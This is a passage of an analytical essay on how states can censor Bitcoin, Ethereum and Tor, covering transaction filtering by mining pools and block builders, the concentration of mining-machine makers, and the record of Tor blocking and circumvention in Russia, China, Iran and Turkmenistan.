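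But filtering continued. Toni Wahrstätter, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, counted blocks by builder instead, and found that the share from builders who left out sanctioned transactions rose from about 25% in November 2022 to about 72% in late 2023. In October 2024, just two of these builders, Beaverbuild and Titan, assembled nearly nine-tenths of Ethereum's blocks.

None of this kept Tornado Cash transactions off Ethereum. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2023) found that their average wait to enter a block rose 85%, from 15.8 seconds in August 2022 to 29.3 seconds in November, an increase few users would have noticed.

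In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the Tornado Cash programs at issue. The court held that the programs are not property because nobody can own, alter or switch them off. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, which removed the legal reason for American firms to exclude Tornado Cash transactions.

The developers fared worse than the program. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to five years and four months for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. US prosecutors also charged a third developer, Roman Semenov, who had not been arrested when Storm was convicted.

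### How long does an excluded payment wait?

Suppose a fraction c of blocks comes from producers who leave a transaction out, and everyone else will take it. Each new block then includes it with probability 1 − c, so the chance that it gets in at exactly the k-th block is c^(k−1) × (1 − c), and the average wait is

1 ÷ (1 − c) blocks.

| Share of blocks that exclude the payment | Average wait in blocks | On Bitcoin | On Ethereum |
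|---|---|---|---|
| 16.4% (F2Pool alone) | 1.2 | 12 minutes | 14 seconds |
| 64.0% (the three largest Bitcoin pools) | 2.8 | 28 minutes | 33 seconds |
| 90% | 10 | 100 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 100 | 17 hours | 20 minutes |

With 90% exclusion, about one payment in a hundred would wait more than 44 blocks, or over seven hours on Bitcoin. That delay would be too long for buying lunch but tolerable for someone moving savings out of a government's reach. The calculation assumes that the payment offers a high enough fee and that the remaining producers stay willing to include it.

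By this measure, a single country can do little. The United States had 36.7% of the world's hashrate in the third quarter of 2026. If every miner there refused a payment and all the others accepted it, its average wait would rise from ten minutes to about sixteen.

### When a majority rejects other miners' blocks

Censors with a majority of the hashrate can block a payment permanently if they also refuse to build on blocks that contain it. Bitcoin's software treats the valid chain with the most computing work behind it, usually the longest, as the true record. Suppose pools with 60% of the hashrate ignore any block with a forbidden payment and extend the one before it. The other miners may get ahead for a while, but the 60% produce blocks faster and will eventually overtake them. The forbidden payment then drops out of the record, along with the reward of the miner who included it. If the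 same pools only left the payment out of their own blocks, it would go through after 25 minutes on average.

*Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining* (Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz, 2026) proves a more general version of this. If no miner has half of the computing power, there are rules that every miner has an interest in following and that give each one its fair share of blocks. If a single miner has more than half, no rules that every miner has an interest in following leave the others any share. The model concerns miners who want more blocks, but a censor with a majority would have the same power.

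Even the threat of rejection may be enough to keep a transaction out of a block, and the pool making the threat may not need a majority of the hashrate. One of the sanctioned transactions that F2Pool left out offered a fee of 0.0034 bitcoins, while a block earns its miner 3.125 new ones. If including the payment added even a 0.11% chance of losing the block, the miner would do better to leave it out. Suppose a pool with 26.6% of the hashrate announces that it will try to replace any block containing that payment, but will give up as soon as somebody else extends the block. It succeeds if it finds the next two blocks, which happens about 7% of the time. The miner who included the payment therefore has an expected loss of 0.22 bitcoins, about 65 times the fee.

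This technique is called feather forking. It is risky for the censor too, since about one attempt in five would waste a block the censor had mined. But if the other miners believe the threat, the censor rarely has to carry it out.

Bribes can also influence which transactions go through. Sarenche, Nikova and Preneel (2025), in *Mining Power Destruction Attacks in the Presence of Petty-Compliant Mining Pools*, note that a fairly small bribe can keep one transaction out, but making miners abandon blocks deep in the chain takes a large budget. They also show that a pool could profit by paying others to reject a rival's newest block, if those others do whatever earns them the most.

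F2Pool seems to have only left the payments out of its own blocks, because other pools' blocks that included them stayed in the chain. Ethereum's builders, however concentrated, can likewise only leave transactions out of their own blocks. Validators decide which blocks count, so rejecting someone else's block would take a majority of the coins that validators have deposited.

To decide which Bitcoin transactions go through, a state would need influence over two or three pool operators. AntPool belongs to Bitmain, the Chinese manufacturer of mining machines. AntPool, its assumed partners and F2Pool together mined 48.1% of blocks in October 2026, so operators with Chinese connections are close to a majority even though China has banned mining at home. Beijing might not be able to direct them all, since some of the partners are based elsewhere and miners could leave the pools.

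### Can miners take the choice back?

The usual reply to worries about pools is that miners would leave an abusive one within minutes. Some history supports this. Coin Metrics' *Granular mining pool mapping with Bitcoin's coinbase outputs* points out that BTC Guild, GHash and BTCC each once had a significant fraction of the hashrate and no longer exist. The changes in pools' shares between May and October 2026 are also too large to be luck alone.

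But miners have little reason to leave a pool because it filters transactions. The lost fee is tiny, and they can't see the transactions in the jobs they're given, so they would have to rely on somebody like b10c to detect the filtering. Protos' *Troubling new Bitcoin research into Bitmain mining proxies* reads the 2024 similarity data as a sign that many miners rarely switch away from Bitmain's templates. A rapid exodus would be more plausible if a pool rejected other people's blocks, because that would be a bigger threat to the value of miners' machines.

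The miners also need another pool to join, and a pool that keeps accepting forbidden payments could itself be attacked. Doger and Ulukus analyse a pool member who submits shares for payment but discards every valid block. With 10% of the world's hashrate, this attacker earns almost exactly what an honest miner would until the next difficulty adjustment. After that it earns 11.1% of the normal total reward, while the pool's operator pays for work that brings in nothing. The Eligius pool lost 300 bitcoins to a simpler form of this attack in 2014. A government with access to enough machines could use the method to bankrupt a pool that defied it, and might make a profit doing so.

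A more lasting remedy would let miners join a pool for the steady income and still choose their own transactions. Stratum V2, which is meant to replace the protocol miners and pools usually use, has an option for this, and the pool OCEAN offers a similar system called DATUM. The miner runs a full copy of Bitcoin's software, composes the block and proposes it to the pool.

Pools have been slow to let miners build their own block templates. Spark's *Block Template Construction* lists only two that do, OCEAN and the much smaller DMND. OCEAN mined 2.9% of blocks in October 2026, up from under 1% in April 2025. Seven companies, including Foundry, AntPool and F2Pool, joined the Stratum V2 working group in May 2026, according to D-Central's *Stratum V1 vs V2 Support Matrix*. That may speed up the change, but a pool can adopt Stratum V2 for its encryption and efficiency and still choose the transactions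 itself. Most mining machines also still need a translation program to use the protocol.

In 2024, Ethereum's developers proposed a design called FOCIL that would make including transactions compulsory. A randomly chosen committee of validators would list pending transactions for each block, and the other validators would reject the block if it omitted any of them while it still had room. Builders could not keep out a valid payment if at least one committee member listed it and most validators enforced the rule. Ethereum had no such rule while Tornado Cash was under sanctions.

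Both remedies depend on miners or validators willing to include transactions that a government forbids. An American company is still subject to American sanctions whether it builds its own blocks or moves its machines from Foundry to a foreign pool.

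## Could a state stop Bitcoin mining through the makers of its machines?

Miners can leave a mining pool in minutes, but they cannot easily change manufacturers, because nearly all competitive mining machines (ASICs) come from three firms of Chinese origin: Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan. A government with power over these firms, or over the factories that produce their chips, might be able to restrict miners in every country at once, which China's 2021 ban did not do.

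Good figures on the makers' market shares are rare. *SoK* (2022), a survey of how blockchains are centralised, found no concrete data on whose machines supplied the hashrate. The best estimate since then comes from Cambridge Judge Business School, which asked mining firms what machines they were running on 30 June 2024. Weighted by hashrate, the 46 answers gave Bitmain 82.0%, MicroBT 15.0%, Canaan 2.1% and all other makers less than 1%.

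These are shares of installed computing power in a mostly American sample, so a maker that sold mainly to miners in Russia or China would look smaller than it is. Reuters' *Dominant Chinese makers of bitcoin mining machines set up US production* (2025) puts the three firms' combined share of production at over 90%. The concentration isn't new. According to *The Looming Threat of China* (2018), Bitmain claimed to have made 70% of the mining chips used worldwide in 2017.

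### From design to machine

Bitmain and its rivals design their chips but have them made by a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. They then mount the finished chips on boards and add fans, a power supply and a case.

The foundry is the hardest part to replace. Smaller transistors need less electricity per guess, and electricity is a miner's largest running cost, so miners using chips from an outdated production line normally can't compete. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, the first mining ASICs used a 130-nanometre process, and mining chips had reached 3 nanometres in 2024. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea make most of the 3-nanometre chips produced for outside customers. These foundries also make advanced AI chips, some of which are already under export controls.

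Assembling the machines is much easier. Canaan says in its newsletter that a small but growing number of large miners buy only the chips and boards and build the rest themselves. In 2024 the American payments company Block agreed to supply Core Scientific with 3-nanometre chips for about 15 EH/s of capacity, although Canaan, a competitor, says progress since then has been unclear.

New manufacturers sometimes break into the market. TheEnergyMag's *Estimating Bitcoin's Hashprice and ASIC Market Growth* (2025) recounts that Canaan launched the first mining ASIC in January 2013 and that MicroBT became a serious challenger to Bitmain in 2019. Three younger competitors are Singapore-based Bitdeer, Auradine, and Proto, which is Block's mining business. TheEnergyMag's *From Exahash to Gigawatt* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025, Bitdeer and Auradine had machines in the same efficiency range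 as the three leaders, the low teens of joules per terahash (a trillion guesses). They are still small, but a miner cut off from Bitmain would have other suppliers.

### How quickly would a cut in supply work?

If all sales stopped, existing machines would keep running, so this chokepoint would take effect only as they wore out or became obsolete.

If every machine lasted exactly four years, their ages were evenly spread, and nobody could buy a new one, a quarter of the original fleet would disappear each year and none would be left after four years. Four years is a reasonable guess at how long firms keep their machines. Firms in the Cambridge survey expected to retire 11.1% of hashrate in the second half of 2024, a pace that would retire the whole fleet in four and a half years.

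But most machines still work when their owners retire them. About three-quarters of the firms that answered a question about old equipment said they repurpose, sell, donate or refurbish it. Owners usually give up a working machine because newer ones have made it unprofitable, and that would no longer happen if a state stopped the supply of new machines.

The effect on profits can be calculated. A machine that uses *e* joules per terahash draws *e* kilowatts for each petahash per second (PH/s) of computing power. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the daily cost of electricity for that petahash is

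cost = 24 × 0.05 × *e* = $1.20 × *e*.

Bitmain's 2020 S19 mining machine uses about 34 joules per terahash, so its electricity costs about $41 a day per PH/s. In April 2026, 1 PH/s earned a record low of $27.89 a day, so the S19 was losing money. Listed mining companies had been phasing it out since early 2025. If world hashrate fell by a third and bitcoin's price stayed the same, income per PH/s would rise by half, to about $42 a day, and the S19 would cover its electricity costs again.

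Many such machines may be in storage. Hashrate Index estimated that 252 EH/s of old equipment had gone offline by April 2026. That equals about a quarter of the world's hashrate that autumn. If all of it still worked and its owners switched it back on, it would make up for roughly the first year of losses in the example. The real reserve is smaller, because some of the equipment has certainly been scrapped.

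The table compares a case in which every machine lasts four years with one in which machines run until they break down. The breakdown rate of 10% a year is an assumption. Income is given in bitcoin per surviving machine.

| Years after the cut | Fleet left, four-year life | Income per machine | Fleet left, 10% break down each year | Income per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 1.3 times | 90% | 1.1 times |
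| 2 | 50% | 2 times | 81% | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 25% | 4 times | 73% | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 0% | – | 66% | 1.5 times |

In the second case the fleet takes more than six years to halve. Higher incomes would also pay for repairs that aren't worth making now. But the table ignores the halving of new coins due in 2028, which would force out some of the rescued machines unless bitcoin's price rose to compensate. The fleet would probably shrink at a rate somewhere between the two columns, and a government would have to keep up the embargo for years to see much effect.

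### A state that kept the new machines

A government could do more damage by keeping the factories running and taking the machines they make. In the four-year example, other miners lose a quarter of the original fleet each year. If the state installs the replacements itself, it will have half the hashrate after two years and a majority soon after. Because total hashrate never falls, other miners' income per machine doesn't rise, and their old machines become unprofitable on schedule.

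With a majority of the hashrate, the state would control Bitcoin and could block any payment. Half of the October 2026 hashrate is about 480 EH/s, which would need roughly 6 gigawatts of electricity with machines that use 13 joules per terahash. That is a lot of power to find in two years and very difficult to hide, but China could manage it.

Makers have also begun to mine more themselves. *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021) reported little overlap between making machines and mining with them, and cited Bitmain's 2018 prospectus, in which hardware sales made up 95% of revenue. By mid-2025 demand for machines was weak, and makers were mining with unsold stock to earn something from it. TheEnergyMag's *Arms Race Flips* (2025) reports that between December 2024 and July 2025 Canaan's own hashrate rose from under 5 EH/s to over 8, and Bitdeer's from 8.9 to 22.5. Neither company is close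 to having a majority of the network's hashrate.

### Could a maker switch the machines off?

Shutting machines down remotely would avoid the long wait for them to wear out, and Bitmain once had the means to try it. In 2017 an anonymous researcher found code in its Antminer machines that made them contact a Bitmain server every one to eleven minutes. A particular reply would make the machine stop mining. The feature was nicknamed Antbleed, and Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitmain Can Remotely Shut Down Your Antminer (and Everyone Else's)* estimated that its abuse could probably have taken half of Bitcoin's hashrate offline.

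Bitmain said it was an unfinished anti-theft feature, meant to let owners shut down machines that a hosting company had stolen or refused to return. The company's examples included a host in Shenyang that withheld about 1,000 Antminers in 2014. Bitmain said it never meant to use the feature without the owner's permission, and there is no public record of anyone using it against miners.

Even if Bitmain's account is true, the feature was dangerous because the machines did not check who was answering them. Brave New Coin reported that anyone who intercepted the connection or took over the server's web address could have sent the shutdown reply. Bitmain and independent developers released corrected firmware, the software that controls the machine, but each owner had to install it by hand.

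Antbleed shows that a dominant maker can put a shutdown switch into much of the world's mining equipment and ship it before outsiders notice. A government could order a maker to do the same and hide it better. Miners can remove a switch like Antbleed by replacing the firmware, though not one built into the chip. In the Cambridge survey, only 44.4% of hashrate ran on the maker's own firmware, while 26.4% used a product called Vnish and 17.6% used firmware the mining firms had written themselves. These figures come from just 31 firms.

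A shutdown would probably also be temporary. Unless the command damaged the hardware, owners could reinstall clean software and restart within days or weeks. The maker would lose its customers' trust, and therefore most of its ability to shut their machines down again.

### What governments have done so far

The United States has taken several actions that affect the makers of mining machines, mostly because of trade policy or fears about Chinese equipment. None was meant to reduce mining worldwide.

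In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs of up to 36% on imports from the South-East Asian countries where makers assembled most mining machines for American buyers, then put them on hold (Fortune, 2025). Such a tariff raises costs for American miners and leaves more machines for miners elsewhere, so it may move hashrate abroad without reducing the global total.

The makers responded to the tariffs by moving some assembly to the United States. Bitmain had started production there in December 2024, Canaan began a trial, and MicroBT was working on its own plans, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese bitcoin mining rig makers shift production to U.S. to avoid tariffs*. *Chinese Dominance in Bitcoin Mining Poses a National Security Threat*, an unsigned brief that urges federal action, calls this evasion, although tariffs are often meant to attract factories. The US government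 could inspect or close assembly lines on its own soil, but the designs are still Chinese and the makers could go back to assembling in Asia.

Customs officers interrupted supply for a time. According to the same brief, they stepped up seizures of mining machines in late 2024 after finding restricted chips from Sophgo, which it describes as a Bitmain subsidiary. The seizures spread to MicroBT and Canaan machines by February 2025, and officials had begun releasing some of the equipment by March.

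The US government blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, citing national security and links to Huawei. TSMC had reportedly stopped supplying the company a few months earlier, after a chip made for Sophgo was found in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. The case suggests that a foundry may not know where its chips will end up. The blacklisting did not cover Bitmain, so it is weak evidence of what would happen to mining if foundries refused to make mining chips.

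In November 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Department of Homeland Security had been investigating Bitmain in Operation Red Sunset. The Block's *US probes Chinese bitcoin-mining machine giant Bitmain over national security concerns* (2025) reports that investigators wanted to know whether someone could control Bitmain's machines remotely to spy or to sabotage the power grid. Tom's Hardware's *Homeland Security thinks Chinese firm's Bitcoin mining chips could be used* describes how they intercepted imports, took machines apart and tested the chips and code. Bitmain denied that it could control the machines and called the allegations "unequivocally false".

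Congress has considered moving American miners to other suppliers. In March 2026 Senators Cassidy and Lummis introduced the Mined in America Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 4251*, 2026). It would create a voluntary certificate for mining sites and pools, and certified sites would have to phase out machines from makers tied to foreign adversaries (Senator Cassidy's office, 2026). A House amendment published that June contains the same programme (House Rules Committee, 2026). If the programme worked, it would weaken Beijing's hold over mining and give Washington more influence, since a larger share of the makers would be American.

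### Who could close every route to a new chip?

John Deaton, an American cryptocurrency lawyer, has called China's control of mining hardware a choke point for American miners, according to Mugglehead. He has a good case, but cutting off miners worldwide is harder, because neither China nor the United States controls every route from a design to a finished chip.

If China ordered its three makers to stop selling, Bitdeer, Auradine and Proto could still send chip designs to TSMC or Samsung. To expand, they would need time, money and production capacity that AI companies also want, but they would have more customers than they could serve. Cambridge Judge Business School describes the barriers to entering this market as formidable, but they would matter less if the company with 82% of the market stopped selling.

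The United States has more influence over the foundries, which depend on American equipment and design software. If it persuaded or forced them to refuse all mining chips, new designers could not replace the lost supply, because they would need the same foundries. But China has its own foundry, SMIC, which had made 7-nanometre mining chips by 2022. The S19 also used 7-nanometre chips. Machines with these chips are uncompetitive today, but they would sell well if nobody could buy anything better.

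A full cut-off would therefore need the United States and China to act together for years. During that time, rising mining income would make smuggling and secret production more attractive. Neither country has tried it. The US government wants mining at home, and China earns money from exporting the machines, so an agreement looks unlikely.

The supply of machines may still be Bitcoin's weakest point if the aim is to reduce mining everywhere, because no other form of pressure reaches miners in every country. There has been no embargo to learn from, so this conclusion rests on the structure of the market and on arithmetic. A government that only wants to keep certain payments out of Bitcoin could act much more quickly through the mining pools.

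## How do states block Tor, and how well do the blocks hold?

Tor's relays run on ordinary servers, so no manufacturer has as much control over Tor as Bitmain has over mining. Most of the relays are outside the countries that censor Tor, so a government that wants to keep its citizens off the network usually tries to block their connections to it.

The simplest way for a state to block Tor is to download its public list of relays and tell internet providers to drop all traffic to those addresses and to Tor's directory servers. This causes little collateral damage (harm to internet use that the government wants to keep) because relay addresses usually host little else.

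Tor's unlisted bridges and its pluggable transports are meant to make blocking harder or more damaging.

### Handing out addresses without telling the censor

Bridges are not on the public list, so users have to get their addresses some other way. Tor Browser, the program most people use to reach the network, comes with a default set of bridges, which a censor can list by downloading the program. Users can request less exposed bridges from the Tor Project through its website, by email or from within the browser, but a censor can request them in the same ways.

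If every request brought a random selection, a censor could soon collect most of the bridges. Bocovich, Breault and colleagues (2024), in *Snowflake, a censorship circumvention system using temporary WebRTC proxies*, put the number of conventional bridges at about 1,900. Suppose each answer contained three of them. After 1,000 requests, a censor could expect to know

1 − (1 − 3 ÷ 1,900)^1,000 ≈ 79% of the bridges.

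The Tor Project therefore has to limit the bridge addresses it gives out without knowing who is asking. It can give the same addresses to repeated requests from one place, or release only some of its bridges at a time. According to a reply in the Tor Project's *Tor in Russia* forum thread, one of its services hands out different bridges each day, so a new bridge may wait weeks for its first users. A censor who sends that service a thousand requests today learns only today's bridges, but bridges still waiting to be released go unused.

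A bridge that someone runs for a few friends is the hardest kind to find, and it also helps the fewest people.

### What each disguise costs the censor

Even if a Tor user connects through a secret address, a filter can block the connection if it recognises the form of Tor traffic. Pluggable transports disguise the traffic, and blocking each of the four main ones has different drawbacks for a government.

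obfs4 hides the protocol. It scrambles everything, including the opening messages, so that the connection looks like a stream of random bytes. The bridge responds only to users who have a secret that comes with its address, which makes it hard for a censor to confirm a suspicion by connecting to it. To stop obfs4, the censor must either find the bridges one by one or block traffic it cannot identify, at the risk of cutting off unrelated programs.

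meek hides the destination by sending traffic through a content delivery network (CDN), a company that delivers web pages for many different sites. An encrypted web connection normally names the site twice, once in the open and once inside the encryption. meek puts a harmless site's name in the open part and the Tor server's name in the encrypted part, which the CDN uses to forward the data. To block this technique, known as domain fronting, a censor has to block the harmless site too.

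Domain fronting depends on companies that can withdraw their support for it. On 1 March 2024 a CDN that Snowflake relied on for its first contact with users stopped supporting the technique, and Snowflake immediately lost about 30% of its users and traffic, with no government involved. CDNs also charge a lot for bandwidth, which makes meek expensive to run at scale.

Snowflake needs domain fronting, or another indirect route, only to set up the connection. The user's software sends a message of about 1,500 bytes by this route to a server called the broker, which pairs the user with a volunteer outside the country, often someone just running a browser extension. The two computers then connect directly through WebRTC, the technology browsers use for video calls, and the volunteer's computer passes the encrypted data to a Snowflake bridge, which feeds it into Tor. If the volunteer closes the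 browser, the user's software gets another volunteer from the broker and resumes where it left off.

In early 2024 these volunteers used about 140,000 internet addresses a day. In an experiment by Bocovich and colleagues, only 38% of the addresses active in one 24-hour period were active in the next. If every address were equally likely to be assigned, a user facing a day-old blocklist would have a 62% chance of getting an unblocked address on each try, and only about a 6% chance of failing three times in a row. The true odds are probably worse, because volunteers with fixed addresses stay online longer and can serve more users.

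Snowflake's volunteers are dispersed, but the system is not decentralised. It had one broker and two bridges in early 2024. A censor gains little from blocking their addresses, because users never contact these servers directly, but a government with authority over their operators could disrupt the system more. The developers concede that any censor prepared to block WebRTC can block Snowflake.

WebTunnel makes a connection to a bridge look like an encrypted visit to a small, ordinary website. The bridge shares a web server with real pages, and only visitors who know a hidden path reach Tor. But a government can block one small site with little disruption to other traffic, so WebTunnel still depends on keeping its bridges' addresses secret from censors. According to the Tor Project, WebTunnel had 60 bridges and more than 700 daily users at its launch in March 2024, and worked in China and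 Russia but not in some parts of Iran.

### Russia since 2021

Russia had more than 300,000 daily Tor users in late 2021, about 15% of the world total, according to *Russia started blocking Tor* by the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI). OONI collects tests that volunteers run on their own internet connections. From 1 December, the tests showed signs of blocking on 15 of the 65 Russian networks OONI examined, including those of the mobile operators MTS, Beeline, MegaFon and Tele2.

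*OONI reports of Tor blocking in certain ISPs since 2021-12-01* (2021), a forum thread, describes tests that reached none of the ten directory servers and none of the 15 default bridges on the blocked networks. On unaffected networks, the tests reached all ten servers and 13 of the bridges. A Tele2 customer in St Petersburg then found that direct connections, default obfs4 bridges, meek, Snowflake and bridges requested from within Tor Browser all failed, but bridges obtained through the website and by email worked. This is one person's test, but it suggests that the authorities had already collected addresses from one of the Tor Project's channels and not from the others.

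meek failed because the network had blocked the Microsoft domain that it used as its harmless front. Many ordinary websites loaded files from that domain, so the risk of collateral damage did not deter the censor here. The damage was limited, however. When someone in the thread tested the domain from 483 points in Russia, it failed at 17 of them, 16 of which were in Moscow.

Snowflake failed for a different reason. Its handshake, the opening exchange of an encrypted connection, included a field that major browsers left out, and Russia's filters looked for that field. Researchers had pointed out this flaw in 2020, but the developers had more urgent work and had not fixed it. After the block, they found the cause with the help of Russian users and released corrected software within a few weeks. Snowflake's users in Russia rose from about 400 at the beginning of December to over 4,000 at the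 end.

That was a big success for Snowflake, but the extra 3,600 users equaled only about 1% of Tor's earlier 300,000 users in Russia. Use of conventional bridges also jumped. OONI found that direct connections still worked on most of the networks it examined, so many people didn't need a bridge. The first wave of blocking was therefore a poor test of whether Tor's disguises could replace direct connections for everyone.

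By 7 December, Roskomnadzor, the internet regulator, had also added Tor's website to the official blocklist. As Fortune (2021) pointed out, this did not affect people who already had the software, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, hosted a copy of the site. The legal basis for the block was a 2017 ruling by a court in Saratov. A higher court overturned the ruling in May 2022 because the Tor Project had not had a chance to take part in the case, but the lower court ordered the site blocked again that July.

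The lawsuit could not have done much to help people connect to Tor. OONI found none of Tor's directory servers or bridges on the public blocklist, so providers had probably received instructions to block the network through another channel.

Over the following months, according to Dingledine's *How Russia is trying to block Tor*, the censors kept looking for new addresses to block and the Tor Project kept replacing the blocked ones. Some repairs took much longer than the first. In July 2022 Russian filters began to check for another peculiarity of Snowflake's handshake, which the developers removed only in February 2023. Russian use fell sharply in between, although the developers could not tell how much of the drop came from the filter and how much from congestion caused by a surge of Iranian users.

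In November 2024 Snowflake use in Russia fell again. In the Snowflake team's tests, most connections now completed the handshake and then stalled after a little data had arrived (*Drop in Snowflake users from Russia and evidence of blocking starting 2024-11*, 2024). According to gus's *Tor in Russia* (2024), Roskomnadzor was also blocking popular hosting companies, which made some bridges on their servers unreachable. The Tor Project asked volunteers for 200 new WebTunnel bridges. Its *It takes a (Global) Village to Fight Censorship* reports that the total passed 300 within a year of the launch.

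The latest documented block, in Russia, shows how quickly a working system can fail. Snowflake connected almost every time from November 2025 to 29 March 2026, according to tests summarised by Lantern, which makes another circumvention tool. The next day it failed almost completely with the standard standalone proxies that some volunteers run. The filter again recognised a handshake. One connection with a different handshake ran at full speed, which Lantern takes as evidence that the censors had not managed to list the volunteers' addresses. On 16 April the Tor Project (2026) announced a version of the standalone program that varies its handshake. Volunteers who used a browser extension did not need the update, because Russia had not blocked them.

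The gaps in Russia's 2021 blocking may have closed since then. OONI thought that the blocking was patchy because each provider implemented it separately. FREE Network's *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026) describes a long shift from that arrangement to a central system that can filter traffic across the country. Access still seems to vary from place to place. In the forum thread *Apparently, a new wave of Tor blocking is underway in Russia*, one user said in January 2026 that ordinary Snowflake had stopped working, although tests cited by Lantern show it working during the same months. Others reported that they could suddenly reach Tor without a bridge.

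The Russian authorities have also blocked OONI's data site, making it harder for Russians to check such reports. According to OONI, the authorities' notice singled out a Russian-language page on whether Tor, Snowflake and another tool, Psiphon, were reachable.

### China, Iran and Turkmenistan

China has blocked direct connections to Tor for years but has done little against Snowflake. In May 2019, when Snowflake had only a few proxies at fixed addresses, China blocked those addresses. Such blocking stopped being a problem once more volunteers ran proxies. The next disruption that Bocovich and colleagues record, in May 2023, halved the number of Chinese users for three days and may have been aimed at something else.

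This is weak evidence that China cannot block Snowflake. The system had at most a few thousand users there at any one time, so the censors may not have thought blocking it was worth the effort. They have since interfered with the introductions by blocking one CDN's front domains, according to notes from a Tor Project meeting around September 2025.

Snowflake's largest test came in Iran in 2022. On 20 September, a few days into the protests over the death of Mahsa Amini, Iranians made up 1% of its users. Four days later they made up 67%, because the government had blocked so much else. Their numbers collapsed on 4 October, when Iran began to filter a handshake that Snowflake's software used to contact the broker. The developers had already written code to disguise the handshake but had forgotten to turn it on by default. After new releases fixed this, Iranian use gradually returned almost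 to its peak.

In these cases the censors tried to block Tor and leave other traffic alone, but Turkmenistan was much less selective. It blocked large ranges of internet addresses, as well as the port that WebRTC programs commonly use to discover their own address. Snowflake had only a few dozen users there, and their number fell to zero at least twice. Snowflake's developers restored access for some of them after months of work.

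Turkmenistan's blocking methods are crude, but they proved harder to get around than Russia's or Iran's. Bocovich and colleagues argue that this is because the internet there barely functions, so further blocking does little extra harm. The risk of collateral damage is a stronger deterrent for a government whose economy needs the open internet.

### Cutting off the whole country

Disguising Tor traffic as other internet traffic doesn't help if the government cuts off that traffic too. Iran has done this repeatedly by shutting down the internet. *Staying ahead of censors in 2025* (meskio and shelikhoo, 2025) reports that Iran disconnected the country for a few days in June 2025, during its war with Israel. Another shutdown began on 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, and lasted two and a half weeks. A third began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked, and largely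 ended on 26 May, after 87 days. In total, Iran was almost completely offline for more than 100 of the first 146 days of 2026.

All Tor transports, including obfs4, Snowflake and WebTunnel, stopped working together in the January shutdown. Snowflake Daily Operations (2026), which raises money to run one of the Snowflake bridges, reports that the number of Iranians using Tor fell almost to zero, both for direct connections and through bridges. During the spring shutdown the government let a few foreign services through again, but Snowflake Daily Operations found that these were not enough for Snowflake to work.

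Tor use recovered when the government restored the connection. After the January shutdown, all three transports had more Iranian users than before, and the number of Snowflake bridge users tripled in six days, though this surge faded during February. The number of bridge users nearly doubled at the end of the spring shutdown, according to Snowflake Daily Operations. The shutdowns evidently did not end people's interest in Tor or their ability to use it afterward, but Tor offered almost no way around the shutdowns while they lasted.

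Russia has a more selective version, in which providers block everything except a list of approved sites. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Crackdown on Bypassing Online Censorship* (2026) dates these restrictions to the spring of 2025. Banking and government services can keep working, which makes the measure easier to maintain than a complete shutdown. A Tor forum user said in early 2026 that mobile connections in their region had been limited to the approved list around the clock for months.

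Users can still bypass an approved list if approved sites share servers with other sites. Users in the same thread described doing this by labelling their connections with the name of an approved site, since many sites use the same CDN. To close this gap, the digital ministry told hosting companies and CDNs in August 2026 to move approved sites to separate address ranges, according to The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026). If they all comply, a provider could block every other address without blocking an approved site, and domain fronting would stop working.

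The website Top10VPN, as reported in Verkkouutiset's *Moskova otti kärkipaikan Internetin sensuroinnissa* (2026), estimated that internet restrictions cost Russia's economy $11.9 billion in 2025, out of $19.7 billion worldwide. That is about half a percent of Russia's annual output. The estimate covers 37,166 hours of disruption, more than four times the hours in a year, so it must count simultaneous restrictions separately. It includes slowed connections and blocked social media as well as full shutdowns. One of the restrictions let users download only the first 16 kilobytes of data from a foreign service.

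Even if the true cost was half as large, the Russian government has accepted a great deal of collateral damage and has since extended the restrictions. The Iranian government kept most of its population offline for nearly three months. Cost may decide how long a government keeps a block in place, but a government that feels threatened enough can still impose even a total block.

### Who still gets through?

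Except during internet shutdowns, determined users in Russia and Iran have usually been able to reach Tor within weeks or months of each new block. Doing so takes patience, recent software and often help from someone abroad. The record is therefore evidence that a skilled minority, such as journalists and activists, can get around the blocks, but it is much weaker evidence that other people can.

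Most Tor users never have to get around a block. On 1 March 2024, Snowflake had about 1.2% of all Tor users and 25% of those who used bridges, so bridge users made up only about 5% of the total. In the most heavily censored countries, ordinary people are more likely to use a VPN than Tor to evade censorship. According to Human Rights Watch, about 57 million people in Russia use a VPN, or nearly 40% of the population.

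Commercial VPNs are easier to block than Tor because they need to advertise and take payments. The Russian authorities have blocked 469 of them. The digital ministry now wants to use AI to make VPN blocking 95% effective, according to The Moscow Times' *Власти задумали массово блокировать VPN у россиян с помощью искусственного интеллекта* (2026). It is unclear how anyone would measure that or whether it is achievable. But even if such a system missed nearly everyone on Tor, stopping 95% of VPN users would change what most Russians can read.

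The government can also make the alternatives more convenient. It requires phone sellers to preinstall MAX, a messaging app from a company with close ties to the state, and has made schools move their communications to it. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) reports that MAX had 77.5 million monthly users in February 2026. WhatsApp lost 9 million users between January and February, about a tenth of its total. Telegram, which the authorities began to restrict on 10 February, lost only 280,000 of about 96 million. Telegram users had little time to react, but the difference suggests that habits can change quickly in some cases and hardly at all in others.

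Tor's user counts are based on requests for the relay list and include only people who manage to connect. The counts cannot show how much a block has achieved, because they do not distinguish people who gave up on Tor from people who switched to a VPN.

The country figures also contain errors. During the January shutdown in Iran, the number of Snowflake users apparently in the United States fell and recovered even more sharply than the number in Iran. Snowflake Daily Operations suggests that the software that assigns addresses to countries had placed many Iranians in the United States, and that the British figures seem to have the same problem to a lesser degree. Iran's official count is therefore probably too low and the American count too high.

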